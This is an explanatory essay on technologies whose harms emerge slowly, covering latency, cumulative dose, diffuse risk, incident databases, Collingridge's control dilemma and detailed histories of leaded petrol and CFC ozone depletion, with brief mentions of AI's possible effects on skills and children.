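# Judging technologies whose harms appear only over generations

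## What makes a harm slow, and why ordinary tests miss it

A slow harm is damage that becomes visible only years or decades after people begin using the technology that causes it. The standard examples are leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and thinned the ozone layer. In both cases, a generation had grown up with the product before anyone could prove what it did. People now ask whether social media and artificial intelligence (AI) also cause slow harms, and historians still argue over how the printing press affected the societies that adopted it. The subject belongs partly to epidemiology, which looks for the causes of disease in whole populations, and partly to technology assessment, which tries to foresee and steer the effects of inventions.

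The delay is part of a pattern that the legal scholar Edward Parson describes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016). The benefits of an innovation tend to be expected, concrete and immediate, and go to particular buyers and sellers, while the harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse and late, and everybody shares them.

Ordinary tests are suited to harms that appear quickly. In a short trial, researchers give the technology to one group, withhold it from another, and compare the two after some weeks or months. This works only if the harm appears before the trial ends and is large enough to show up in the comparison. Incident reporting depends on somebody noticing a specific injury, connecting it with a product, and telling a regulator, a newspaper or a database. A harm can fail to meet these conditions in four different ways.

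### Four ways a harm can be slow

The simplest reason a harm is slow is long latency, the time between first exposure to a technology and the appearance of the harm. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, typically appears 20 to 50 years after a worker first breathes asbestos dust. A two-year trial of anything with that latency will find no harm, however many volunteers it enrolls, because none of them will have had time to fall ill. Incident reports also work poorly, because by the time the illness appears, the patient has often changed jobs several times and the doctor has no event to report, only an old employment history that may not come up.

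Other harms come from a dose too small to matter on any one day. They depend on total exposure, which is how much contact a person has with the suspected cause and for how long. Suppose a person takes in one unit of a substance a year, and the body needs ten years to clear half of what it holds. The body holds just under one unit after one year and about seven after ten, and if the intake never changes, the amount levels off at about fourteen. Researchers running a one-year trial would be examining people at about 7% of the level they will eventually reach, and might correctly report no harm. There is also no single day on which anyone could file an incident report. If the person stops taking in the substance, half of what has built up is still there ten years later.

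Parson's history of environmental regulation describes two slow harms from fat-soluble chemicals, recognized decades apart. In the early 1960s, Rachel Carson drew public attention to the build-up of these chemicals in living things. Thirty years later, Theo Colborn and colleagues found that some of them also damage the hormone system, at much lower concentrations.

A harm can also be tiny for each person but large across a country. Parson reports that the Chernobyl reactor fire of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards, through injuries and acute radiation exposure, and that a United Nations forum projected about 4,000 early deaths from cancer among some five million people who received lower doses. (An earlier UN estimate was 10,000.) The lower estimate amounts to one extra death for every 1,250 people, in a population where cancer kills very roughly one person in five anyway. Doctors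 cannot tell which cancers the reactor caused, so scientists can only estimate the total from what they know about dose and risk. To detect a rise from 20% to 20.08% by the usual statistical standards (80% power, 5% significance), a trial would need nearly four million people in each group, followed until they died. More participants would solve this problem, though not the problem of long latency, but nobody runs trials of that size.

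The remaining kind of slow harm arises outside the body. A technology changes how institutions work or what people habitually do, and the change then affects people who never chose it. A household without a car, for example, still lives in a town whose shops moved to the ring road because the neighbours drive. If researchers gave cars to half of the town's carless households in a trial, they would find that the cars helped the recipients. But the trial would miss the loss of the nearby shops, because that loss fell on both groups before the trial began. Nobody would report it as an incident either, because it is an inconvenience that has become normal. And a child born in the town afterwards never knew it before the change, so has nothing to compare it with.

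### What incident databases leave out

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two of the public databases that collect reports of harm from AI systems. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be "sudden", so harms that build up without a precipitating event are unlikely to appear. Li and colleagues give the example of the loss of creativity and critical thinking, which would take months or years to measure.

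Widening the definition of an incident seems to have done little to capture slow harms. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts "an event, circumstance or series of events", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor. Sexualised depiction accounted for 316 of them and sexual exploitation for another 131, while compulsive use, a slower harm, accounted for 79. They assigned no incidents to their categories for desensitisation, loss of creativity and the erosion of trust in public information.

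Those zeros are poor evidence either way, because we would expect them both if the harms did not exist and if they accumulated in private. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading their counts as a ranking of importance, because public reporting favours events that are acute, visible and open to legal action. They find a similar gap in the tests that companies run before release. Testers usually judge a chatbot one reply at a time, but weeks of conversation can make a child emotionally dependent on the chatbot even if no single reply breaks a rule.

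### When there is nobody left to compare

All of this assumes that some people are unexposed, but a successful technology tends to leave no one unexposed. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the general problem in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). If everyone in a population has the same exposure to a necessary cause of a disease, neither of the two standard methods can detect that cause. Comparing sick people with healthy ones, or following a cohort (a group of people who share a starting point) over time, can then show only what makes some people more susceptible than others.

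If everyone in a population had smoked the same amount, researchers would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer, as Marmot points out in *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001). Even where exposure varies, a major cause can explain little of the variation between individuals. Among the British civil servants in the Whitehall study, age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7% of the variation in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers die of something else. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. So when a study reports that a technology explains a few per cent of the variation in an outcome, readers cannot tell from that figure alone whether the technology causes very little of the harm or nearly all of it.

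The comparison group can also disappear because people refuse to take part, and with AI this happened within a year. The evaluation group METR (2026) had run a trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. In August 2025 it began a second trial, eventually with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. More programmers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also hurt recruitment. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they were unwilling to do without AI. The raw results pointed to a speed-up of 18% for returning programmers and 4% for new ones, with margins of error that included no effect. METR judged the data an unreliable signal and thought the true speed-up was probably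 larger. The trial measured a benefit, but a study of whether programmers lose skills by using AI will also need people willing to work without it.

When everyone seems to have been exposed, there are partial substitutes for comparing exposed and unexposed people. *Investigation of Outbreaks Complicated by Universal Exposure*, a guide based on the kind of investigation used for food poisoning, recommends asking when people met the suspected source and how much of it they had, since the exposure may turn out not to be universal. Researchers can also compare whole populations. Marmot's example is a set of villages, some with clean water and some without, where the difference in childhood illness between villages is more informative than any difference within one. Such comparisons support weaker inferences, partly because villages also differ in ways other than their water, and those differences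 could affect illness too. Group totals also don't show which individuals got sick. A country could have many smokers and much lung cancer even if the cancers were among the non-smokers. Epidemiologists use the term ecological fallacy for the mistake of assuming from the totals alone that the smokers are the ones with cancer.

### The control dilemma

Late evidence of harm is a serious problem because technologies become harder to change over time, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that avoiding a technology's harm requires both knowing that the harm exists or is coming and being able to change the technology, and that these conditions rarely hold at the same time. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his observation that in the early stages, while control is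 still possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling the technology. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reports that Collingridge called the information half the "prediction horn" and the power half the "control horn". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the effects on social life. Seventy years later the effects were obvious, but changing the car meant changing the many other technologies that had come to depend on it. Writers on technology now call this lock-in. Genus and Stirling stress that the power half involves more than missing facts. Experts and firms with a stake in an established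 technology can deflect criticism of it, and competitors put their effort into improving the prevailing design and stop exploring others.

Collingridge's dilemma doesn't require the harm to be slow, but slowness makes it worse because the technology becomes locked in before the evidence appears. If a harm shows after three years, the industry is still young and has few customers. By thirty years, suppliers, pension funds, town plans and everybody's habits have come to depend on the technology. It is hard to say in general how much worse the dilemma becomes, partly because Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) observe in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*.

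### Where the dilemma is weaker than it looks

Taken literally, the dilemma implies that societies can never control technological risk, and Parson thinks history plainly refutes this. Against the information half, he argues that a new technology need not bring new kinds of danger. Most of the environmental risks that industrial countries have managed well came from flows of energy and materials, such as smoke, waste and solvents, whose effects chemists and doctors already understood. Even a disruptive invention, in his phrase, "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Against the power half, he returns to the example of the car. Governments did clean up cars, though only after letting millions of dirty ones onto the road, and Parson thinks controls have roughly kept pace with growth since.

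Croy also questions Collingridge's logic, arguing that prediction comes in degrees, while Collingridge writes as if people either can predict or cannot. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast than those of a petrol car in 1908. Genus and Stirling say Collingridge's own work allows for this, since knowledge of similar past decisions can help people avoid big mistakes even when they know little about the new device.

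The objection refutes the absolute version of the dilemma, but how much of the weaker version survives depends on the kind of harm. Parson concedes that catching up counts as success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible change in nature in the meantime, and with substances that accumulate, nobody knows early on whether that condition will hold. He also finds that regulators have struggled most where the *mechanism* of harm was new, as with smog, acid rain and CFCs, whether or not the technology was. They also struggle where the harm comes from how people respond to an invention, and his examples include smartphones and social media. No system classifies habits the way the periodic table classifies elements, and a rule aimed at the device may miss the behaviour that causes the harm.

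Knowing about a harm early is not enough by itself to prevent it. Lead was a known poison, and in 1925 scientists publicly warned against putting it in petrol, so a lack of foresight hardly explains that case. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct.

### Telling good warnings from bad

An early-warning indicator is something measurable now that changes before the harm is visible. For example, the level of a poison in the blood rises before anyone falls ill. A missed harm is one that the responsible people declared absent or never looked for. A false alarm is a warning that later evidence does not confirm.

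The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) uses a similar pair of terms but defines them by what governments did. Its "false negatives" are cases where warnings existed and no preventive action followed, and its "false positives" are precautionary regulations that later proved unnecessary. Both labels need care when harms are slow. If a warning concerns damage thirty years off, ten years without visible damage do not make it false. If a government acts in time, the harm never appears, and the warning looks much like a false alarm.

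Reversibility is how fully, how quickly, and at what cost people can undo an effect once its source stops. It is separate from severity, since a mild harm may outlast a severe one by a century.

Leaded petrol and CFCs are useful cases because their harm is proved and the record runs from the first warning to the remedy. The printing press and social media work largely through habits and institutions, and their effects are still disputed. The two unfinished cases are AI's effects on thinking skills and on culture. Because all six cases were chosen for contrast, they can show how warnings succeed or fail, but not how often.

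## Leaded petrol: a century from first warning to last sale

Leaded petrol is petrol with a small amount of tetraethyl lead, a liquid that stops the fuel from igniting too early. Early ignition makes an engine "knock", and in 1921 this was holding back the more powerful engines that General Motors (GM) hoped would help it overtake Ford. That December, Thomas Midgley's team at GM's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that two to four grams per gallon cured the knock for about a cent. Filling stations began selling the fuel in February 1923, and it was still sold somewhere in the world until 2021.

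Physicians had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous, but they did not know whether tiny amounts of it, spread by car exhausts over a whole population, would hurt anyone.

### Sales begin without experiments

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz describe the response to his letter in *A 'Gift of God'?*. One official wanted the Service to run experiments. The director of the division that would have done the work objected that it might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. So the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, wrote to ask the industry whether it had considered public health. Midgley replied that it had, very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was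 still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

In his own letter, Cumming described lead poisoning as cumulative and often the result of taking in minute quantities every day. The Service therefore already had reason to think that ordinary use, though a fair test of a fast-acting poison, would be slow to reveal any harm from lead. The description in the letter comes from Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* volume. Herbert Needleman was a leading figure in the later fight over lead, so his judgements of his opponents need more caution than his dates and documents.

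GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to run the first experiments, which were on animals. The contract eventually gave the Ethyl Corporation, set up to sell the additive, a right of "comment, criticism, and approval" before publication. In late October 1924, before the results came out, workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and convulse. Of the 49 men there, five died and 35 others had severe neurological symptoms. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau announced that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Critics at Harvard replied that the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time. The physician Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, pointed out that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned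 the fuel.

### The conference of May 1925

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington for a one-day conference. The companies blamed the deaths on careless workers and argued that drivers and pedestrians faced no comparable exposure. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

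The main evidence that leaded petrol was safe was the absence of visible harm. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that 27 months of public sales "should have sufficed to bring out some mishaps and poisonings". This was evidence against one fear, that exhaust would quickly poison passers-by. Kovarik (2005) recounts in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* that the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had told newspapers a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania in people along the street. That warning turned out to be a false alarm.

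But 27 months without apparent harm was very weak evidence against slow poisoning, as people at the conference recognised. Haven Emerson of Columbia University objected that counting deaths left out functional and mental damage in survivors. A doctor who had treated the New Jersey workers described men who had no symptoms but were excreting lead. Even Hayhurst, a paid consultant to Ethyl, had private doubts. In a letter a week before the conference, he agreed with a colleague that lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

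Henderson made a much better forecast at the conference itself. He predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead, and the Senate did not seriously question its safety until 1966. Henderson reasoned from the known behaviour of a cumulative poison and from how fast cars were spreading, without any measurements from the streets.

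He and Hamilton wanted the companies to prove the fuel safe before selling it. Most of the public health professionals thought it unfair to ban a useful product without definitive proof of harm. Ethyl agreed to suspend sales while a committee of medical scientists investigated.

### Seven months and 252 men

The committee had to report quickly, and its study took seven months. It covered 252 men in Ohio and no children. Of the men, 77 drivers and 57 garage workers used leaded petrol, 36 drivers and 21 garage workers did not, and 61 men came from factories with heavy lead dust. The investigators found some damage to red blood cells and a slight storage of lead, but no obvious poisoning.

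The committee used a laboratory test by Ethyl to estimate how much lead the public would breathe. Ethyl's researchers could not account for 70% of the lead in the exhaust and concluded that it must have stayed in the engine. Reid Hunt, a committee member, used this result to make what he called a very tentative estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. In 1977 the air in Philadelphia held 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms, 65 to 80 times as much. Traffic growth caused some of the difference, but Kovarik also blames the test, because an engine can store lead for only a limited time before it starts to come out.

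The committee reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that states regulated it. It acknowledged that its sample was small and the exposure short, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead led to chronic disease. It urged Congress to pay for continued research, which "must not be allowed to lapse".

The research lapsed anyway. Kehoe, the industry's toxicologist, wrote that industry, not the public, should pay for further studies because there was no immediate danger. For the next 40 years, Ethyl and GM funded and conducted all the research on the additive. I think the 1926 verdict was defensible as an interim one.

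Treating that finding as final was a mistake, and governments abroad soon made it too. A British committee took advice from Kehoe and Cumming and concluded in 1930 that leaded petrol posed no risk even to policemen on traffic duty.

### The alcohol alternative

In 1925 the companies also argued that tetraethyl lead was necessary. That April Midgley told chemists that it was "the only material available" to stop knock. Kovarik shows from company papers and published research that this was untrue and that Midgley knew it. In 1921 Midgley had driven a car to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30% alcohol and praised the fuel there. A blend of 10% to 20% alcohol stopped knock as well as lead did, and according to a Commerce Department report printed just before the conference, two dozen other industrial countries routinely used such fuels.

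Alcohol clearly worked in engines, but it is less clear that anyone could have supplied the whole country with it cheaply. Midgley put the price of alcohol made from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while the Ford company quoted 10 to 20 cents. Lead cost one cent per gallon of petrol treated, and in 1923 Midgley calculated that Ethyl could make about $36 million a year from a fifth of the market. Benzene, another rival additive, turned out to cause cancer.

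The conference dropped a planned discussion of alternatives. One committee member, C.-E. A. Winslow, recommended continuing the search for them, but the final report left his recommendation out. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl's product as unsafe. When a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began studying alcohol fuel in 1974, he knew of no earlier work on it.

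### How "normal" came to mean "natural"

Robert Kehoe was Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that GM, DuPont and Ethyl had endowed. He based his central argument on a comparison at the Dayton plant, where he measured the lead excreted by men who handled tetraethyl lead and by men with other jobs, whom he called unexposed. Because both groups excreted lead, Kehoe concluded that it was naturally present in everyone and so could not be doing much harm.

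Critics objected that the second group had been breathing the plant's fumes too. Kehoe eventually accepted this and looked for a better comparison group, which he thought he had found in a remote farming village outside Mexico City. The villagers also excreted lead, and their food and utensils contained it. Kehoe took this as proof that lead was natural and therefore harmless, but he had shown only that it was common. People had been smelting lead and using it in pottery glazes for thousands of years, so the villagers could have been exposed to it without petrol, and even a natural level of lead could be harmful.

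The mistake also leads studies to underestimate harm. Suppose exposed workers carry 30 units of lead, the supposedly unexposed carry 20, and a person in an uncontaminated world would carry less than one. Comparing the two groups can show only the effect of the last 10 units, because both carry the first 20. If the first units do the most damage, the study may find almost no effect even though everyone in it has been harmed. This is a version of the problem Geoffrey Rose described, in which a whole population shares the exposure.

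Kehoe also gave volunteers measured amounts of lead for months or years, and argued that the body reaches a balance between intake and excretion. But a steady level of lead may still be harmful. For decades, doctors used thresholds derived from these experiments, 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dl) for adults and 60 for children. These marked the point at which a doctor would notice symptoms.

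### Patterson's baseline

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, supplied the missing baseline, though he had not been studying health. He was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, but stray lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair kept spoiling his measurements. He had to develop unusually strict methods to keep it out of his samples.

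Patterson realised that the contamination was itself a finding. He and his colleagues used the same methods on things that predated modern industry or lay far from it, including deep-sea fish, ancient mummies and Greenland ice, whose layers can be dated. Needleman and Gee say that he estimated people's exposure at 100 times the natural level in his 1965 article, and that his group put lead in the body at about 600 times the natural level. Either number refutes Kehoe's claim. Patterson proposed calling the common level "typical" and keeping "natural" for the level before human contamination.

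Kehoe reviewed the article for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. At Senate hearings in 1966 he testified that lead was an inevitable part of life on Earth. Patterson replied that nature moved about 10,000 tonnes of lead a year, while industry and transport emitted millions. He had already turned down research money from Ethyl. The Public Health Service did not renew its contract with him, and the American Petroleum Institute ended its contract with him too.

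Patterson had shown that modern lead levels were unnatural, but not that they were harmful. He argued that damage probably increased continuously with dose rather than beginning at a threshold, but he had no data on people with and without that damage.

### Needleman's teeth

Needleman, a paediatrician, began collecting such data in the 1970s, once federal money for lead research had become available. Lead in blood mostly reflects recent exposure, so he measured lead in children's milk teeth, which store it over years. He and his colleagues collected teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren near Boston, none of them known to have had lead poisoning. They gave psychological tests to 58 children with high tooth lead and 100 with low. The high-lead children did worse on intelligence, language and attention, and none of the 39 other factors the team examined could explain the differences. Teachers'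 reports of poor classroom behaviour also rose with tooth lead. Needleman and Gee put the loss at 5 IQ points.

A study of this design can't rule out every other difference between the families. The industry fiercely opposed the results, which were published in 1979. In 1991 two psychologists who had served as experts for lead companies accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Inquiries by his university and the federal government found errors in the published work but no misconduct.

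British scientists were still cautious in 1988, when a Medical Research Council group accepted that the evidence fitted a small effect on children's test results but would not conclude that ordinary urban levels were definitely harmful. Stronger evidence came from studies that followed children over time. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues, including Needleman, pooled seven of these studies from several countries. They found that a rise in blood lead from below 1 to 10 µg/dl was associated with a loss of about six IQ points, a larger loss than between 10 and 20. Most of the harm therefore occurred far below Kehoe's thresholds, at levels where he had seen no effects.

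The industry called a 5-point loss of IQ small. In one child it is too small for a parent to notice, but across a population it roughly doubles the share of people who score below 70. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70, which is two standard deviations below the mean. If everyone loses 5 points, the mean falls to 95, a score of 70 is only 1.67 standard deviations below it, and the share below 70 rises to about 4.8%. The share above 130 falls from about 2.3% to 1.0%. Among a million children, that is roughly 25,000 more scoring below 70 and 13,000 fewer scoring above 130.

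The calculation assumes that everyone loses the same amount. Ordinary test results would probably not show such a shift, because test publishers periodically reset the average to 100.

### Why lead left petrol

The American phase-out began mainly because of catalytic converters, which had little to do with protecting children's brains. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhausts, and GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, announced that it would fit converters to its cars. Converters use platinum to clean exhaust gases, and lead ruins the platinum, so cars fitted with them needed unleaded fuel.

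Medical officers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a separate rule based on health, in case someone invented a converter that could tolerate lead. In 1973 the agency ordered a phased cut in the lead content of all petrol, to 0.5 grams per gallon within five years. Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that nobody had been shown to have been poisoned by lead in the air. They won at first, but in 1976 the appeal court upheld the rule in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The judges held that action under the Act should "precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". They also let the agency consider petrol together with other sources of lead, which mattered because lead from every source builds up in a child's body. The Supreme Court left the ruling in place.

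The phase-out then produced some of the best evidence against leaded petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by 50% and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. If petrol contributed little to the lead in people's bodies, as Kehoe had maintained, halving it should have made hardly any difference. Other sources were shrinking too, as food companies stopped using lead solder in cans, so petrol may not account for the whole fall. But researchers in northern Italy traced petrol lead by its isotopes, forms of the metal whose proportions vary from mine to mine, and confirmed in 1983 that it was a substantial source of human exposure.

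West Germany was the first European country to act, cutting the limit on lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. Britain, where a major producer of the additive was based, moved more slowly until a public campaign changed government policy in 1983. The European Community agreed on unleaded fuel in 1985, largely because Germany now wanted catalytic converters to protect its forests from air pollution. Lead damages these converters, so protecting equipment was again part of the reason for removing lead from petrol.

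The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1995, but poorer countries kept buying it. In 2010 two former executives of the British producer were convicted of bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep using the fuel. Our World in Data lists Algeria as the last country to ban leaded petrol for road vehicles, in 2021, 99 years after Clark's letter.

### Estimates of the long-run damage

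*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) gives the most quoted estimate of the total damage. It calculates that over 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dl in early childhood, and that lead had lowered the population's IQ by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 were the worst affected, losing an average of 5.9 points, so the 5-point shift worked out above is close to what they may have experienced.

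McFarland and colleagues took blood lead levels from 1976 onwards from national surveys that tested 11,616 children. No such surveys exist for earlier years, so the team worked out how blood lead had tracked petrol use between 1976 and 1993 and applied that relationship to petrol use back to 1940. They then used the results of the 2005 pooled study to convert each blood lead level into lost IQ points, and added up the losses.

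The total of 824 million points is therefore an estimate rather than a measurement. The figure for the older generations depends on a relationship fitted to years when lead from petrol and lead from other sources were falling together, and paint, pipes and food cans may have contributed quite differently in 1950. Two quantities that both decline steadily will also match closely whether or not one causes the other. The total includes lead from every source, so it overstates the damage from petrol alone. It leaves out any loss among people born before 1940, though the average is taken over a population that includes them. The conclusion that most people born between 1951 and 1980 had blood lead now considered too high is much more reliable than the total. UVA Today's *Generation X Is in the Bullseye for Lead Exposure* (2025) describes a later estimate that lead caused 151 million cases of mental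 disorder in the United States. That estimate uses the same kind of reconstruction and has the same weakness.

Claims that lead increased crime are more disputed. American violence rose and fell roughly two decades after childhood lead exposure did, and Needleman found more antisocial behaviour among adolescents with more lead in their bodies. But many other things changed over those decades. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies and found that publication bias had exaggerated the effect. After correcting for this, they estimated that falling lead exposure might explain 7% to 28% of the drop in US homicides. On that evidence, lead probably increased crime, but most of the decline had other causes.

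Lead still kills people, partly because what cars emitted remains in soil and dust. In November 2026 the European Environment Agency's *Blood lead levels have fallen by 60% in Europe* put premature deaths linked to current exposure at 62,000 to 310,000 a year. The higher figure accounts for evidence of harm at lower exposures, so the fivefold range reflects much the same uncertainty that divided Kehoe and Patterson in 1965. Both figures cover lead from all sources, including old water pipes and battery recycling, so neither measures deaths from petrol alone.

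## CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are small molecules made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Thomas Midgley, whose team had put lead into petrol, developed them as refrigerants in 1928 with the chemist Albert Henne. He did both projects for General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire. Refrigerators at the time used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which are all poisonous, and leaks had killed people in their homes. At a meeting of chemists in 1930, Midgley inhaled one of the new gases and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

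CFCs hardly react with anything, so they do not burn, and in ordinary amounts they do almost nothing inside the body. Their stability also suited them to spray cans, foam insulation and the cleaning of electronic parts, and by 1974 factories were making about 800,000 tonnes a year. A longer and larger safety trial, which might have revealed the harm from lead, would have cleared CFCs, because they do not injure the people who handle them.

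Rain, seawater or chemical reactions clear most pollutants out of the lower atmosphere within days or years, but CFCs survive all of these. They remain in the air until currents carry them into the stratosphere, where most of the world's ozone lies between about 15 and 30 km up. Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. High in the stratosphere, that light is strong enough to break CFCs apart.

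The British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11, one of the two most common CFCs, almost everywhere he sampled the air on a voyage to Antarctica in 1971 and 1972. He and his colleagues suggested using it to trace the movement of winds, and wrote in 1973 that it posed "no conceivable hazard". At less than one part in ten billion, it was harmless to breathe. But nothing in the lower atmosphere destroyed the gas, and they had not considered what would eventually happen to it.

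### One chlorine atom, many ozone molecules

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked that out in a paper in *Nature* in 1974. They reasoned that ultraviolet light would knock a chlorine atom (Cl) off a CFC molecule, and that the atom would then take part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, chlorine monoxide meets a lone oxygen atom and gives up its own. Adding the two together, the chlorine and the chlorine monoxide cancel out:

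O₃ + O → 2 O₂

A chlorine atom turns an ozone molecule and a lone oxygen atom, which could have formed more ozone, into ordinary oxygen. It can then repeat the process, destroying roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

Even small quantities of CFCs mattered because chlorine is a catalyst, which drives the reaction that destroys ozone without being used up. The ozone layer weighs about three billion tonnes, several thousand times as much as the CFCs produced in 1974. If each chlorine atom could destroy only one ozone molecule, the industry could have carried on for centuries without anyone noticing the damage.

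Molina and Rowland based their forecast of ozone loss on laboratory chemistry. At the time, nobody had observed a decline in ozone or measured CFCs in the stratosphere. Balloon flights in 1975 found CFCs there, at concentrations that fell with height much as they had predicted. This confirmed that CFCs reached the stratosphere and broke down there, but not that they were depleting ozone.

### Spray cans, and estimates that kept moving

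Governments acted on this forecast surprisingly quickly. Around half of the CFCs sold in the United States went into spray cans, where other propellants or simple pumps could easily replace them. Many Americans stopped buying CFC spray cans before any law required it. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community did less, agreeing in 1980 to cap its CFC production capacity and cut CFC use in spray cans by 30%. World production fell for some years, then began to rise again as sales for air conditioning, foam and solvents grew.

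Meanwhile, the official forecasts kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if emissions continued at a steady rate. Its central estimate was about 7% in 1976 and 16.5% in 1979. In 1982 it gave a range of 5% to 9%, and in 1984 a range of 2% to 4%. The estimates changed because chemists were remeasuring the speeds of the dozens of reactions in their models, not because the atmosphere had changed much. Correcting one speed could double or halve the estimate.

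By 1984 a reasonable official could have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on the remaining uses of CFCs, and the Reagan administration let the proposal lapse.

All four estimates included only reactions between gases. Revising the speed of those reactions could not reveal a loss that depended on something else, so even the full range of estimates, from 2% to 16.5%, understated how wrong the forecasts might be. Global ozone fell by only a few per cent, though much sooner than the models implied, and the loss over Antarctica was far greater.

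### The record from Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since 1957, using a Dobson spectrophotometer. This instrument compares sunlight at wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with sunlight at wavelengths it absorbs weakly. The measurements are given in Dobson units, 100 of which equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure (NOAA, 2026).

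The average October ozone level over Halley, in Antarctica, was around 300 Dobson units until the early 1970s, but had fallen to about 200 by 1984. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin waited to publish because an ageing instrument could have produced the same trend. They brought in a replacement, which gave the same low readings, and checked a second station about 1,600 km to the north, where the decline was smaller. In a paper published in May 1985, they correctly attributed the decline to chlorine from CFCs, though the chemical mechanism they suggested was wrong.

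A single station found the hole because it had a baseline. Without 15 years of unremarkable earlier readings, a value of 200 in 1984 might have seemed normal for Antarctica.

NASA's software marked satellite ozone readings below 180 units as suspect but kept them, contrary to the popular story that it threw them away as errors and so delayed the discovery of the hole by years. In July 1984 NASA's scientists noticed a cluster of marked values over Antarctica in the data for the previous October. They had reason to doubt the satellite when they compared these values with those from the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units, but the station's figures were wrong. The team still submitted a summary of its findings for a conference in August 1985, three months after Farman's paper was published. NASA had set its threshold by what scientists expected ozone to do, which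 made a real collapse look like a fault. Because the software had kept the readings, the team could go back to them and show that the hole covered the whole continent.

### What the polar clouds do

The ozone-destroying reactions proposed in 1974 cannot explain the Antarctic ozone hole. They need single oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere over the pole, and most of the chlorine there is normally bound in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that reactions on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds release this chlorine.

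In winter a ring of wind called the polar vortex circles Antarctica and cuts off the air inside. With no sunlight, that air cools to around −80 °C, cold enough for thin clouds to form even in the very dry stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles the two harmless compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

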